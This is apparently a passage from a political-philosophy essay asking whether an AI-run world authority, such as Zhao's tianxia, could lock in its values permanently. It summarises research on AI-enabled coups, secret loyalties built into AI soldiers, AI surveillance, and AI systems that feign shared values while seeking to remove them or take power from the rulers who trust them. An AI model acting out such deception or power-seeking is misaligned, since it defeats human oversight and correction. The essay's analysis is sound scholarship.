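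Xu and Bai both make tianxia safer for critics partly by leaving out the world government that Zhao thinks the world needs. Zhao could keep that government and adopt Bai's legal rights, but the rights would protect critics only if a sub-state's court could protect someone the centre had declared a threat to harmony, and the centre obeyed the court.

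## Would a world authority running on AI be harder to undo?

Bai's rights would protect people only while the centre obeyed the courts. If it stopped obeying them, its subjects could only hope for its collapse. Kant gave some grounds for that hope, because he expected a soulless despotism to decay into anarchy. Anarchy would be terrible, but it would let people start again. Several researchers now think advanced artificial intelligence could take that chance away by removing most of the causes that have brought down bad governments.

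All this is hypothetical, because no world authority over AI exists. Governments have mostly agreed to summit declarations, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, and a United Nations scientific panel and dialogue, none of which can overrule a state.

### What value lock-in means

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs the future and can no longer be corrected. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman analysed it in a 2022 report, now available as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). In their definition, powerful actors might come to hold many different values before a certain moment, but after it they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

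Whether a government is a tyranny and whether it can be undone are separate questions. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but his tyranny lasted twelve years. A kind government, on the other hand, could permanently enforce its founders' moral opinions. If European governments had been able to do this in 1700, they would probably have made slavery legal forever.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how a world government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to preserve a constitution. His argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make AI soldiers and police follow the AGI's interpretation. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them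 all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

Copying errors would hardly matter. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million.

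### Distance

Fang concedes that technology can largely solve Kant's problem of distance, but someone still has to notice when a governor ignores an order. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme solution, in which a separate AI watches each person who might be disloyal. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world economic output.

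However, they note that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. One decade at the fastest rate would cut the bill to about $2 trillion, roughly what the world spent on its armed forces in 2022, and two decades at the slowest rate would cut it to about $19 trillion. The estimate covers only the computing, and chip factories would have to produce far more than they do now. But a dominant government might not need to watch everyone, and could concentrate on stopping anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

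AI inspectors could also prevent remote governors from replacing the law with their own will, the abuse that Kant's argument from size suggests. But if the centre's laws were unjust, the inspectors would enforce them in every village.

### Officials who refuse

Every past ruler has needed other people to carry out his orders. The crowd in Bucharest jeered at Ceaușescu, but he fell because the army stopped defending him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could free rulers from this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts, and those systems could pass it on to the successors they help build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover or break into other people's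 computers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders stay in power with far fewer supporters. These arguments concern systems that nobody has yet built, and *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presents the threat as convincing, acknowledges there is little empirical work on it.

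A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to check it. If the AI's goals differ from his, he has made it easy for the AI to take power for itself.

AI might also help with Kant's problem that anyone set over a ruler would be just as tempted to exempt himself from the law. An AI official need not be tempted. If its designers made it enforce the law against everyone, including the head of state, it might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened officer would. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups.

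But someone has to write the law and decide when the AI has misunderstood it. A ruler who can correct the AI can also make it obey him, but its mistakes become permanent if nobody can correct it.

### People the ruler doesn't need

Kant expected rulers with rivals to leave their people free, because those rulers needed the wealth that free people produce. 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed Tom Davidson about the coup paper, similarly argues that industrial states needed educated and empowered citizens to remain competitive, which helped democracy, and that AGI would reverse the trend. Even a ruler with plenty of oil needs engineers and guards, but a ruler with enough capable machines could do without them.

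A despot who ruled through AI wouldn't necessarily treat people badly, since a very rich government could feed and house everyone at little cost. Finnveden and colleagues think it would also have little reason to censor people, because they could no longer threaten it. Freedom of the pen would then be worth much less than Kant thought, because people could print whatever they liked without changing anything.

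### Rulers who don't die

Caplan thought that tyrannies were most vulnerable when a new generation of leaders took over. But ageing may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators must therefore lose power in other ways, so longer lives alone would not make their regimes permanent.

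Besides lengthening a ruler's life, AI could preserve his regime after he dies. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate him closely and had filled the leadership, the police and the army with copies. No successor could then have denounced him, as Khrushchev did in 1956. MacAskill also expects most future minds to be AIs whose designers choose what they want. If people eventually learn to choose their children's preferences as well, a regime could create subjects who sincerely love it, so it would not need to watch them.

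A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, then use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the regime had a 10 per cent chance of failing at each stage, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which would last over 10,000 years in total. If the chance of failure started at 10 per cent but halved at each later stage, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. These numbers are invented, but they show that a regime can last indefinitely without being perfectly secure, if its chance of failure falls fast enough.

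### Could it really last?

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that lock-in is feasible but leave open how likely it is. They are confident that values could be stored, but less confident that AI systems could be made to follow them. They admit that people currently understand less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. But they think a dominant government would find the problem easier than today's companies do, because it could ban competitors and test for as long as it liked.

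*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never help it trample on other countries. One option is to build systems that refuse to help create any successor that lacks the same guarantee. But developers can't yet steer a single system reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. *Against Coercion* (2026) expects attempts to force values on advanced systems to fail, because the systems would pretend to share those values while looking for ways to remove them.

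Loyal systems might also change as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often, consulting several copies that have had different experiences, and keeping them away from arguments that might change their minds. In an extreme case, a government could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so its AI systems never faced a question the founders hadn't answered. This would make lock-in easier but sacrifice the lively competition that Kant wanted from peace. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about hackers, who might find one weakness that affects the whole of a centralised world.

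These doubts make permanent lock-in uncertain, but they are not very reassuring. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if a government lost control of its AI systems, those systems would be more likely to end up in charge than to leave the world in anarchy. People would then probably not get the chance to start again. A despotism could also be much worse than the one Kant feared without lasting for ever. MacAskill isn't confident that the developments he describes will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely lasting effects.

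A world authority running on AI could become hard to remove even if nobody intended that. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes human institutions that gradually lose the experts and skills they need to govern. In this scenario, no institution has a reason to pay to rebuild that expertise, because the money could go to AI systems that already do the work better.

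### Tianxia's safeguards under automation

Zhao wants the sub-states' armies to restrain the centre. The ratio of six divisions to three relies on armies growing slowly, because a ruler has to find and feed the soldiers. If factories can build soldiers, the balance could change within a few years. If the centre's forces doubled every year while the others did not grow, its six divisions would become more than a thousand in eight years.

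Control of the software would also matter. Suppose the sub-states bought their AI soldiers from the company that supplied the centre. If the company had built a secret loyalty to the centre into every soldier, the sub-states would have no independent armies. Their rulers might find this out only when they tried to revolt.

AI could help the sub-states overcome one obstacle to starting a revolt, which is that each ruler wants another to go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI "treaty bots" could verifiably enforce agreements between states. Several sub-states could use them to commit their forces to act together if the centre broke a particular rule. But the centre could make an equally binding threat to attack any sub-state that joined. If machines enforced both commitments, they might also start a war that none of the rulers still wanted.

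Free migration would restrain a ruler much less if AI systems did the work, because he would have little reason to fear losing his engineers. It would still be worth keeping, since people could move to escape an oppressive local custom.

A complete tianxia would also give one government dominance over the world, the condition under which the 2022 analysis argues that lock-in could last millions of years. Keeping some countries outside would help only if they stayed strong and had different values. MacAskill points out that separate states could each lock in their own values if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

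### Harmony as an instruction

Suppose the centre instructs its AI systems to minimise hostility between peoples. The systems can't measure hostility directly, so the designers choose a sign of it, such as the number of protests or angry messages. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that people and AI systems tend to pursue such a proxy instead of the value it stands for. The quickest way to reduce angry messages is to stop people sending them. King Li made the same mistake, but he needed men to kill his critics, and the people could still drive him out.

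Finnveden and colleagues would reply that a government need not rely on a crude measure, because it could store a whole AI mind that had spent years discussing with the founders what they meant by harmony. This would avoid many stupid results but make the dispute over who defines harm more serious. An official who wrongly decides that silencing people does no harm can be replaced, and his successor may decide differently. But if an AGI preserves his judgement perfectly, the people he silenced will never have their case reconsidered.

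Zhao's revised golden rule tells the systems to ask people what they don't want done to them, but their answers would mean little if the government had designed their preferences. The government could then win people's hearts by shaping what they want. Zhao requires assent because it distinguishes a world order from a conquest, so he would need some way to exclude assent that the ruler had produced.

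Confucian improvement already blocks reforms that would reduce a ruler's power. If designers wrote this rule into the AI systems, it would also apply to proposals to change it, so the centre could keep it in force forever.

### What Zhao says about AI

Zhao has written about AI mainly as a danger to human existence. Xuejian Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* reviews Zhao's 2022 book, which discusses "super artificial intelligence", meaning AI that is more capable than AGI and conscious of itself. Zhao thinks that today's systems lack self-awareness, but that an AI with both self-awareness and free will could rewrite its own programs and society's rules to suit itself. If it invented a universal language, it could also reinterpret every other system in that language. Zhao therefore wants humans to build self-destruct mechanisms into such AIs.

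He also connects AI with tianxia. According to Zhou, Zhao argues that the world needs a new kind of politics to control capital and power, and that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. Zhou takes this to mean that a global authority would restrict dangerous behaviour. One good reason to want such an authority is that a country gains little safety by restricting a dangerous technology if its neighbours don't. But this argument also means the authority would always have an emergency to justify its power, which is what worried Caplan.

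Zhao worries about an AI that stops obeying people, but the lock-in researchers also worry about one that obeys a few people too well. A self-destruct mechanism might stop a disobedient AI, but the ruler of an obedient one would have no reason to use it. If the centre controlled the mechanisms in every sub-state's systems, it could threaten to shut down the sub-states' armies and power stations.

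In his later interviews Zhao is more hopeful. He tells Hanafi that super AI might work as an add-on to human minds and make smart democracy "smarter and less ideological". He also imagines a new encyclopedia, supported by AI and the internet, that gives equal respect to the knowledge of all civilisations. He blames political, financial and media powers for manipulating the public, and doesn't single out technology companies there. In the 2024 interview, Zhao expects human-AI cooperation and the security of global systems to become more important political questions than regional power struggles.

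In the same interview he supports his warning to hegemons with Mao Zedong's remark that where there is oppression, there is resistance. This is close to Kant's expectation that despotism decays. People may well keep resisting under an automated government, but this would endanger the hegemon only if resistance could still succeed.

### A constitution that expires

Stability can be good, because people may reasonably want a ban on torture to be very hard to repeal. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. For example, AI systems could prevent a coup but still carry out the result of an election that the government lost.

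MacAskill and Rose Hadshar go further in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note they describe as work in progress. They think the first project to build AGI might gain so much power that it became a world government in practice. They would therefore prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run the project under a temporary agreement, which the members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Governments founded the satellite organisation Intelsat under a similar arrangement in 1964.

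Zhao would object that this leaves most of the world outside. MacAskill and Hadshar answer with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join their coalition, only 31 per cent thought so. This is a reason to be careful about a world vote, but excluding peoples gives them no say in an authority that might end up ruling them. Under the note's proposal, they would get a share of the benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty.

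Kant considered a smaller case of lock-in in his essay on enlightenment, when he asked whether a church assembly could bind its members by oath to an unchangeable creed. He answered that such a contract would be void, even if the supreme power confirmed it, because it is a crime against human nature for one age to prevent the next from correcting its errors. But he thought people might accept a fixed creed for a short time while they looked for a better one, as long as everyone was free to criticise it in print.

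A temporary world authority could formally meet Kant's condition. But by the time its agreement expired, it might be strong enough to refuse to renegotiate. To prevent this, its members would have to keep their own computing centres, and AI systems that the authority could not switch off, until it had given up its power.
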